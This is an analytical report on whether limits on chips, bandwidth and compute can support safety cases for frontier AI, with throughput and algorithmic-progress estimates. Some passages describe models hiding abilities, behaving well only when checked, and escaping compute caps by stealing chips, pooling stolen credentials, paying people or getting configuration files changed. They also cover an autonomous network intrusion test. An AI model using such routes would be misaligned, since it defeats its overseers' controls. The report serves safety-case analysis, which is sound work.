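# Compute, Hardware and Physical Constraints as Limits on What Frontier AI Can Do

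## What it means for a limit to stay fixed as models improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is software, but it needs chips, electricity and a network link to the outside, and it can change physical things only if people or machines act on its output. Engineers can measure all of these, for example by counting the chips in a building, the bits sent across a cable or the hours used on a laboratory instrument. A limit on one of these amounts stays the same when a better model replaces the old one, which is unusual among the reasons people give for thinking an AI system is safe. This report calls this a fixed limit. It is harder to say how much safety a fixed limit provides, because a better model can do more with the same chips and may also be better at getting hold of others.

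### How developers make and run a model

Developers train a model by running a program that gives it an enormous number of examples, mostly text. The program repeatedly adjusts a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, so that the model's next guess is slightly better. The weights are the finished model, and anyone who copies them can run it on their own hardware.

Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and uses the most computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

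Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens. Every token takes computing work to process. Compute means both that work and the hardware that does it, and people count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

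For years most gains in ability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 more of them have come from post-training and from using extra compute at inference, when the model works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. So a limit on the chips available for inference restricts how many copies can run at once and, to some extent, how capable each copy is in practice.

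### Safety cases and their usual grounds

A safety case is one way to set out the reasons for judging a model safe enough to release, or to use inside the company that made it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A case also needs a scope (which system, used how, for how long) and objectives (the standard of safety to be met). In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

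Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on simply following design rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

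*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that its AI is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm in question in any realistic setting. To support this, a red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause the harm, designs stand-in tasks that require the same strategies, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training on those tasks. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm if left alone, but claims that safeguards such as monitoring would stop it. The red team then looks for the best available way past the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also accepts that the model could cause the harm, but claims that it would not, because it has behaved as intended across a wide range of situations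 and will continue to do so.

Arguments that a model is safe usually rest on one of three grounds: it cannot cause serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it would not try. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth, deference, for a time when people would have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had already earned their trust. They expect developers to rely on inability first and move towards deference as models grow more powerful. Buhl and colleagues use the same categories and also doubt that inability will remain the main argument for long.

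In a later scheme, set out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, separately from the arguments and evidence that support them. They expect real cases to mix the types. They wanted a new scheme because older engineering cases assumed that a system was built to a precise specification and that its behaviour would not change after approval, whereas developers of large AI models discover what a model can do only after training it.

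As models become more capable, all three grounds can weaken together. A model that failed the stand-in tasks last year may pass them this year, and the tests are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group METR, finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators constrained by the cost of compute. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such a model might hide an ability, which undermines evidence of inability, or behave well only while someone is checking, which undermines evidence of trustworthiness. Safeguards are also affected. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a UK AI Security Institute study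 which found that present oversight depends on features of today's models, such as their tendency to reason in readable text, and that many of these features are likely to erode. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the institute's own testing that many of these features were weakening, some faster than expected.

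*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case that shows how much arguments from a model's inability have already weakened. The paper lists the open objections to this case, which is based on an earlier one by Google DeepMind. One is that tools, memory and accumulated context could give a model a capacity for stealth that the tested version lacked. Many of the objections would defeat an argument that relied on inability alone. The case withstands them because it rests mainly on safeguards, and the paper finds good reason to remove the inability argument altogether.

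How much safety several protections provide together depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten protections add nothing. Dung and Mai were writing about techniques for making models behave safely, and they count an extreme or sudden rise in capability among the conditions that could defeat several techniques at once. They conclude that a protection with different weaknesses from the rest can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same reasoning seems to apply to the grounds of a safety case.

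### Resource times efficiency

Fixed limits are candidates for a protection of that sort. One inequality covers all of them:

**work done ≤ R × e**

Here R is the amount of the limited resource available over a stated period, such as chip-hours in a month. Efficiency, e, is the maximum useful work the system can get from one unit of that resource. "Useful work" has to mean progress towards a specified result. The number of tokens written would be a poor measure, because a good model may need only a hundred tokens to reach a result that a bad one fails to reach in a million.

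Improving a model does not by itself change R. If a company installs new weights in a room with 100 chips, the room still has 100 chips. Developers can also define a limit on the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A company reaches that kind of limit by building a better model, which makes the limit useful for pacing development. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a model can gain abilities while its recorded loss stays the same. A chip count does not depend on how the model was trained, and by itself it does not show what the chips can accomplish. That depends on e, which a better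 model can raise.

Suppose a company keeps a model on 100 chips, and the harm it worries about would require searching one million code files for exploitable flaws within 30 days. In that time, the chips supply R = 100 × 24 × 30 = 72,000 chip-hours. If the model can search 2 files per chip-hour, it covers at most 144,000 files, about a seventh of what the harm needs, so the margin is a factor of about seven.

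There are three ways round the limit:

- **Raise e.** A successor that searches 14 files per chip-hour covers 1,008,000 files on the same chips. Speed is not the only route. A model that could cheaply pick out the 14% of files worth searching would finish the job at the old pace.
- **Acquire more R.** With 600 additional chips, rented or stolen, the original model also covers 1,008,000 files.
- **Have something outside R do the work.** Suppose the model persuades or pays 1,000 people to search 900 files each on their own computers. They cover 900,000 files, the chips cover 144,000, and the search is complete. The company's records still show 72,000 chip-hours.

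The last of these leaves the inequality perfectly true. It just no longer bounds the total, because R never included the people.

Gains in efficiency (e) and chips (R) multiply. Tripling either one alone gives 432,000 files, which is not enough, but tripling both gives 1,296,000, a ninefold increase. An analyst who checks each gain separately and finds that it falls short of the sevenfold increase needed could therefore wrongly conclude that the limit holds.

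At the original rate the search would take 208 days, so the 100 chips only delay the harm unless there is a deadline. Efficiency also tends to rise from one model to the next. Even if the limit stays fixed, a margin of m lasts d × log₂(m) months when e doubles every d months. A sevenfold margin would last just under three years if efficiency doubled every year, and about eleven months if it doubled every four months.

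### What holds a limit in place

So far we have treated R as fixed unless someone acts to change it. How hard it is to change depends on what keeps it fixed, and there are four broad possibilities.

| What holds the limit | Example | What it would take to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | No signal between two data centres travels faster than light | Nothing would do it |
| The existing stock of equipment | The number of advanced AI chips in the world | Manufacturing and construction, over months or years |
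| A device built to restrict | A chip feature that blocks unapproved use | Tampering with the device, replacing it or going round it |
| A setting in software or policy | A cap on the tokens a user may generate per day | A decision, a stolen password or a persuaded administrator |

Two limits with the same value can belong in different rows. A ceiling of 10,000 tokens per second might be the top speed of the installed chips, or it might be a line in a configuration file. A safety case that gives only the figure leaves out this difference, which is large because a model that is good at breaking into computers or persuading people could get the configuration file changed. A limit set in a configuration file is fixed only in the sense that better models do not automatically change it. It can fail for the same reason as the safeguards around it, which is the correlation that Dung and Mai warn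 about. A limit imposed by a device is harder to remove, though how much harder depends on the device and on who can physically reach it.

No one can change the limits set by physics, but many of them are too loose to prevent much. For example, light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel half the Earth's circumference, and that delay would stop few plans for doing harm.

Limits set by existing equipment may better combine being tight with being slow to change. But each case needs evidence that the limit is tight, and that evidence can be thin. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, judge it difficult to say how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. The limit also depends on which equipment the model can reach. In the example, the room has a stock of 100 chips, and nobody can make another 600 inside it. The world outside has far more than 600,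 however, and a mixture of network settings, money and law keeps the model from using them. If the model can reach the outside, the limit is only as strong as those barriers.

Whether a fixed limit supports an inability argument or a control argument depends on where the limit holds. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if the model were running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A developer who relies on having few chips in its own building is therefore making a control argument, and has to show that the model cannot access other chips. Only physics, or a scarcity that extends to every realistic setting, could support a claim of inability in this strict sense.

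## How much work, and how fast, a given set of chips can do

The example of the room with 100 chips used an invented efficiency of two files searched per chip-hour. For a real model, the calculation starts with how many tokens the chips can produce in total and how quickly any one copy of the model can produce them. These are quite separate quantities. For example, a rack of chips that produces 35 billion tokens in a day may still need more than a week to complete a single long chain of reasoning.

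### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

An AI chip has arithmetic units, which multiply and add, and memory, which holds the model's weights. The chip has to move the weights from memory to the arithmetic units before it can use them. Bandwidth is the amount of data it can move this way each second.

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens. Fetching therefore takes little time compared with calculating, and the speed of the arithmetic units limits how fast prefill runs. For every token, the chip also saves some intermediate results in a store called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them.

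During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Token 50 depends on token 49, so the chip cannot work on both at once. For each new token, it must fetch the weights again, along with the cache for all the text so far, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of decode, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model with seven billion weights on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. The weights take up 14 GB and the chip can move 2,039 GB per second, so fetching them all for each token takes about 7 milliseconds. This limits one conversation to at most about 145 tokens per second, while the arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Operators use more of that arithmetic capacity by batching, which means serving many conversations together so that each fetched weight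 is used for all of them. Batching greatly raises the chip's total output, but each conversation is still limited to about 145 tokens per second.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which the research organisation published in May, applies the same reasoning to much larger machines. For each stage it uses the formula

**time = max(compute time, data-movement time)**

Epoch uses the longer of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can fetch the weights for its next calculation while still doing the current one.

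Epoch's example uses Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. It was then the most capable open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on Epoch's index. At half a byte each, the weights take 500 GB. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips with a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

On this rack, each conversation in a batch needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic in total. Data movement takes 869 milliseconds for the weights, however many conversations share them, plus about half a millisecond per conversation for its cache. Operators can have the arithmetic units read the next batch's prompts while the current batch is writing, so the whole cycle takes whichever total is longer:

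- With 100 conversations, data movement takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic only 150. The rack writes 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 per second.
- With 869 conversations, both take about 1.3 seconds, and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens per second.
- With 2,000 conversations, arithmetic takes 3 seconds. Total output is still 667,000 tokens per second, and each conversation runs at less than half the speed it had with 869.

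Real systems fall short of this. Epoch fitted its formula to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. It found that the chips achieved 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 output tokens per second. The bandwidth figure is low partly because the formula leaves out the time chips spend passing data to each other. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found a similar gap in measurements of much smaller models, run one conversation at a time. The bandwidth formula overstated the benefit of moving to faster chips by a factor of three in those measurements.

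For a safety case, overestimating is the better error, since the real system does less than the formula allows. But some of the bandwidth is lost to software, and good engineers (or a model that is good at engineering) could recover some of that without changing the hardware. A developer who wants an upper bound should therefore probably use the figure from the specification sheet, though the calibrated figure is better for predicting the rack's current performance.

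### A day's output from one rack

At 400,000 tokens per second, one rack produces about 35 billion output tokens a day. Figures that Epoch collected on heavy users give a sense of scale. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most were input, and Epoch estimates the output at around 1 million tokens per employee per day.

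One rack could therefore serve between 1,400 and 35,000 heavy users if their requests are short, but far fewer if the requests are long. Epoch's estimates for all of the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 range from 20 billion output tokens per second down to 500 million, depending only on how much text the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes. The figures below for one rack assume that it slows down in the same proportion as the whole stock.

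| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | World's Blackwell chips, output tokens per second | One rack, output tokens per second | One rack, output tokens per day | Heavy users one rack could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400,000 | 35 billion | 1,400 to 35,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120,000 | 10 billion | 400 to 10,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,000 | 860 million | 35 to 860 |

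Generating each token takes more work in a longer conversation, mostly because the cache is larger. In Epoch's example, a conversation of about 8,500 tokens has a cache of roughly 280 MB. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is about fifteen times as large, or 4.2 GB. For every token, a batch of 120 such conversations has to move about as much cache data as weight data, and conversations cannot share caches the way they share weights. The arithmetic per token also grows with the length of the text.

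The lower rows are the realistic ones for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. Epoch uses 25,000 input tokens because coding agents average about that much per request, and some coding sessions run to several hundred thousand. A developer worried about a rogue coding agent can't safely rely on the bottom row, which is forty times tighter than the top one, because the agent can influence the length of its context. If it can split its work into small pieces that each need only a short prompt, it moves back up the table on the same hardware. In the inequality, context length is therefore part of e, and R covers only the rack.

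The last column compares only amounts of text, and a token from a better model may be worth much more than one from Kimi K2.6.

### Why more chips add copies more easily than speed

A stream is a single copy of the model writing a single sequence of tokens. For each token, moving 500 GB at 576 TB per second takes 0.87 milliseconds, which would allow 1,150 tokens per second. At 30% bandwidth efficiency, it takes 2.9 milliseconds. Adding the 5-millisecond delay gives 7.9 milliseconds per token, or about 127 tokens per second. At that speed, the model writes a 750-word letter in eight seconds and about 11 million tokens in a day.

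Suppose a plan needs 100 million tokens of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. A single stream would take nine days to generate them. The same rack could generate 100 million tokens in just over four minutes if the work could be split into thousands of independent pieces.

Operators can speed up a single stream with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. According to Epoch, the best versions triple output at a given batch size, which would raise the stream's speed to roughly 380 tokens per second and shorten the plan to about three days.

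The delay accounts for 5 of the 7.9 milliseconds, so more bandwidth could save at most 2.9. Even if the weights arrived instantly, the stream could not exceed 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Kimi K2.6 would come fairly close to this limit when running a single stream on the whole rack. It uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so the stream has to fetch about 16 GB per token, and at Epoch's calibrated values it would generate about 196 tokens per second.

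Adding chips can even make a stream slower. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why. When an operator spreads a model over more chips, each chip has a smaller share of the weights to read. But a model works through its calculation in layers, and several times in each layer the chips have to stop and combine their partial results. The more chips there are, the longer this takes. In a simplified form of Erdil's model, with N chips,

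**time per token ≈ L × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + T/N**

where L is the number of layers and T is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The first term is waiting and grows with N. The second is reading and shrinks.

For Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, T (the time one Nvidia H100 chip takes to read all the weights) is about 42 milliseconds. The best group size is 26 chips, which spend about 1.6 milliseconds reading and 2.6 waiting per token, and Erdil gives the maximum speed as 234 tokens per second. With 104 chips, reading falls to 0.4 milliseconds but waiting rises to 5.9, so the stream slows to about 160 tokens per second. It is better to use 104 chips to run four copies of the model, each on 26 chips and each producing 234 tokens per second.

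Erdil's rule of thumb is that time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large generates text half as fast. His analysis is rough, and he notes that connecting the chips differently would reduce delays in large groups of them, but the speeds it predicts are close to those that commercial providers achieve.

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia are more optimistic about large groups in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). They assume a network that combines results in 1.5 microseconds in any group of more than 16 chips, up to 128. On that assumption, speed keeps rising across the whole range, but total output still rises faster. Going from 8 chips to 128 raises the maximum speed of a single stream of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights, from 52 tokens per second to 661, a factor of about 13. Maximum total output rises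 from 44,000 tokens per second to 1.5 million, a factor of 34. This exceeds the sixteenfold increase in chips because the extra memory leaves room for many more conversations' caches.

The two studies disagree about where speed stops improving, mainly because of differences in network speed. So anyone who wants to limit the speed of a single stream has to consider the links between the chips as well as the chips.

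*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the maximum speed for one stream as memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. For a 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, that is a few tens of tokens per second on even the fastest single chip with conventional memory. Some manufacturers therefore build specialised chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster memory on the chip itself. SRAM holds very little, so a large model needs a great many of these chips. Davies and colleagues model an SRAM chip with 512 MB, against 96 GB for a conventional one.

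Cerebras avoids some of this by making each chip from an entire silicon wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras hardware runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens per second, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that speed, the plan with 100 million dependent tokens takes a day and a half.

Davies and colleagues find that SRAM and wafer-scale designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than conventional ones for serving users at ordinary speeds. They also think hardware can fairly easily reach 2,000 tokens per second for one user, while 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or some other advance in algorithms.

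A limit on serial speed is one of the more robust fixed limits, because buying more of the same chips can't remove it. But it only matters for plans with a deadline and a long chain of dependent steps. Searching a million files for flaws, for example, has no such chain. For other kinds of harm, it isn't obvious how long the chain is, and a more capable model may find a shorter one.

### More compute per problem makes a model more capable

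Besides producing long chains of reasoning, a model can turn inference compute into ability by making many attempts at the same problem or by working as an agent that uses tools and keeps notes (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. An evaluator who ran the model ten times would most likely see no successes and report that it could not do the task.

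The method only works if someone or something can recognise a success. This is usually easy in hacking, because the attacker either gets in or does not. Checking whether a new chemical process works might require a laboratory.

A compute limit is therefore a soft cap on ability. Halving the number of attempts from 500 to 250 only lowers the chance of success from 99% to 92%, whereas halving it from 100 to 50 lowers it from 63% to 39%, so the cap has to be tight before it makes much difference. It also has to cover all the compute the model could use on one problem. If a company gives each of 1,000 users a small allowance, but a model with stolen credentials could pool them, the total of those allowances is what matters.

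Long reasoning is also limited by how fast a single copy of the model runs. Running a thousand copies allows a thousand attempts at once, but it does not make one long chain of thought finish a thousand times sooner. A building full of slow chips is therefore better suited to problems that can be solved by many short attempts than to problems that need a single long one.

Current law mostly ignores all this. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Ansari points out that this threshold does not count inference. He suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute when running the model. The numbers are illustrative, but the threshold does miss such models, and a limit on the chips available for inference would cover them.

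### Supply, demand and the shortage of 2026

Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, as companies install more and better chips. It puts the inference capacity of Blackwell chips alone at 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Demand seems to be growing even faster. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has the total across all providers. Epoch also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as the staff of Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could supply that for short requests but mostly not for the longest ones. Epoch concluded in May that a compute shortage was near, if it had not already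 begun, and noted that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

These measures of demand are imperfect, as Epoch acknowledges. Prices changed over the period, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, so a tenfold rise in tokens could mean a much smaller rise in computing work.

I doubt that the chip shortage does much to keep a rogue model or a criminal from getting chips, because a shortage mostly raises prices, and a higher price does not stop someone who needs only a little computing power. It might stop a project that needed a sizeable share of the world's chips, but that protection weakens as supply grows. When supply grows 3.4 times a year, a sevenfold margin measured against world supply lasts about 19 months, even if models never become more efficient. Growth in world supply does not weaken a limit set by the fixed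 number of chips in a room.

### What it costs to break into a network

Whether any of these limits would constrain a harmful task depends on how much compute the task needs. There is now a good figure for one such task, breaking into a simulated company network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of tests on Zero Energy, its hardest such network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger defences than the one a model first beat in April, and its builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

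The conditions favoured the model in some important ways, so the $168 figure can't be taken as the price of breaking into a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse or limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the model more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

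The $168 is a little over half the daily allowance that Apple reportedly gives some engineers. At the prices Epoch used for Claude Opus 4.7, it buys about 2.8 million output tokens. One stream at 127 tokens per second would generate them in six hours, and one rack, at the 120,000 tokens per second typical of coding agents, would generate them in 23 seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be larger than Kimi K2.6 and cost more to run per token, so these figures could easily be off by a factor of several.

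That hardly changes the conclusion. Suppose live defenders and a normal starting point made the attack a hundred times as expensive. It would then cost $16,800 and take 280 million tokens, which one rack could still produce in about 40 minutes if most of the work could run in parallel.

A developer could not solve the problem by allowing far fewer chips either. Holding a trillion weights in memory, at half a byte each, takes seven H100 chips. At the rental price Erdil assumes, $2 an hour per H100, seven chips cost $216 for 15.4 hours, which is already more than the median attack cost. A compute cap tight enough to rule out this attack on a single network would therefore come close to ruling out running the model at all.

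A weaker model's failure is not much evidence either. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that the institute thought the model might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The limit starts to matter when the harm requires scale. Attacking a million networks at 2.8 million tokens each would take one rack 270 days at the coding-agent rate, and about nine years at the rate for the longest contexts. A company that kept a model on a single rack could reasonably claim that the model could not finish such a campaign before someone noticed. But GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a median cost of $429 on the same network. If the compute needed for each attack fell by the same proportion as the cost did between those two models, the 270 days would shrink to about 106.

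## How better algorithms stretch the same hardware, and where physics stops them

The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by about 60% from one OpenAI model to the next. AI costs often fall this quickly, and better chips usually explain only part of the drop. Much of the rest comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer get the same result with less compute. The term covers model design, the training procedure and, despite its name, the training data. In the inequality work done ≤ R × e, algorithmic progress raises e but not R, so its speed determines how long a fixed limit keeps its margin.

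### Three quantities that people confuse

A claim such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" could refer to the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability. If a model with a given test score took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year, and an equally good one takes 10^25 this year, the gain is sixfold. The claim could also refer to the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability, for example to answer a set of exam questions. Or it could refer to how much better the best model gets in a year if nobody uses more compute.

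The efficiency of training a model and the efficiency of running it can improve at very different speeds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model takes much less compute to run, but someone had to train the large one first. A developer can also train a model to reason at length before answering. This raises its score for fairly little extra training, so training looks more efficient, but each answer then takes more compute.

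### How fast costs fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the fall in training compute. Any single test is a poor ruler for this, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. They then assumed that

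**ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

where k is the ability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share the same methods and differ in training compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so each year a developer could reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute.

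The values of k differed quite a bit across the three families, and the range for the yearly gain is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

By the same equation, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were frozen. The best models have actually improved by 0.55 units a year, which is about the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would have removed a little less than half of the improvement.

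In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices to measure the cost of running models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, although the programming data were thin. Some of this drop came from cheaper chips and some from competition between providers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so none can charge much more than the chips cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year.

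Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science test, the price of a score in the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. This is a problem for anyone relying on a dangerous new ability to stay expensive. But the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the science test constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate.

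The highest estimates are for catching up, when other developers repeat what a leading one has already done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes each level of ability on an index of ten tests and fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing the goal is achievable, and they can train on data that the leading models generate. Overall, the author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

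A commenter on the MIRI post objected that two inefficient starting models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for weak methods with enormous compute, so almost any later model would look like a great advance. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average. The commenter conceded the point but noted that removing two models had still changed the average considerably.

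The median has other problems too. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference, where this method does not count it. Still, the commenter agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide enough to change most conclusions about how long a limit lasts.

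### Some gains need scale

A developer with little compute may not get all of these gains. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what had produced that gain. They removed modern innovations from a small model, retrained it each time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10.

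Most of the rest seems to come from replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the change of design. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies that gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could explain.

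Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates from experiments using less than 10^18 FLOP to training runs of about 10^23. The study also mostly leaves out better data and post-training, which Epoch thinks matter a great deal. In one early case, distillation preserved 97% of a model's ability using 3% of the original training compute. Models have also kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come only from scale.

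A developer limited to small training runs therefore probably gains less than sixfold a year from new designs, but can still benefit from better data. If that data comes from a larger model that someone else trained, the compute used to produce it doesn't count toward the small developer's cap.

### How long a cap lasts

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a cap with a margin of m stops preventing the harm after t years, when g^t = m. The earlier doubling rule, rewritten for yearly gains, is therefore

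**t = ln(m) / ln(g)**

| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Years a margin of 10 lasts | Years a margin of 100 lasts | Years a margin of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Inference, algorithms only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | Training compute (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16× | Catching up, median (MIRI) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60× | Catching up, weighted average (MIRI) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

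Making a cap ten times tighter adds the same amount of time however tight it already was, about 16 months at sixfold progress.

The threefold figure for inference fits best for a fixed set of chips in a locked room. The chips do not improve, so falling hardware prices make no difference, but the developer can replace the model with one trained elsewhere. If the limit is a budget in dollars, cheaper chips and competition also matter. Prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a 100-fold margin lasts 2 to 2.9 years.

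The sixfold estimate is the right one for a cap on training compute meant to stop the leading developers, while the catch-up estimates suit a cap meant to stop everyone who comes after them, including anyone who wants to reproduce a dangerous ability that a leading model has already shown.

These rates apply only if some model can already do the harmful task at a known cost. If none can, m is unknown. The developer then has to track what models can do with a fixed amount of compute and judge how far today's models are from the dangerous ability, which is much harder than measuring a cost.

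### Training thresholds and downloadable models

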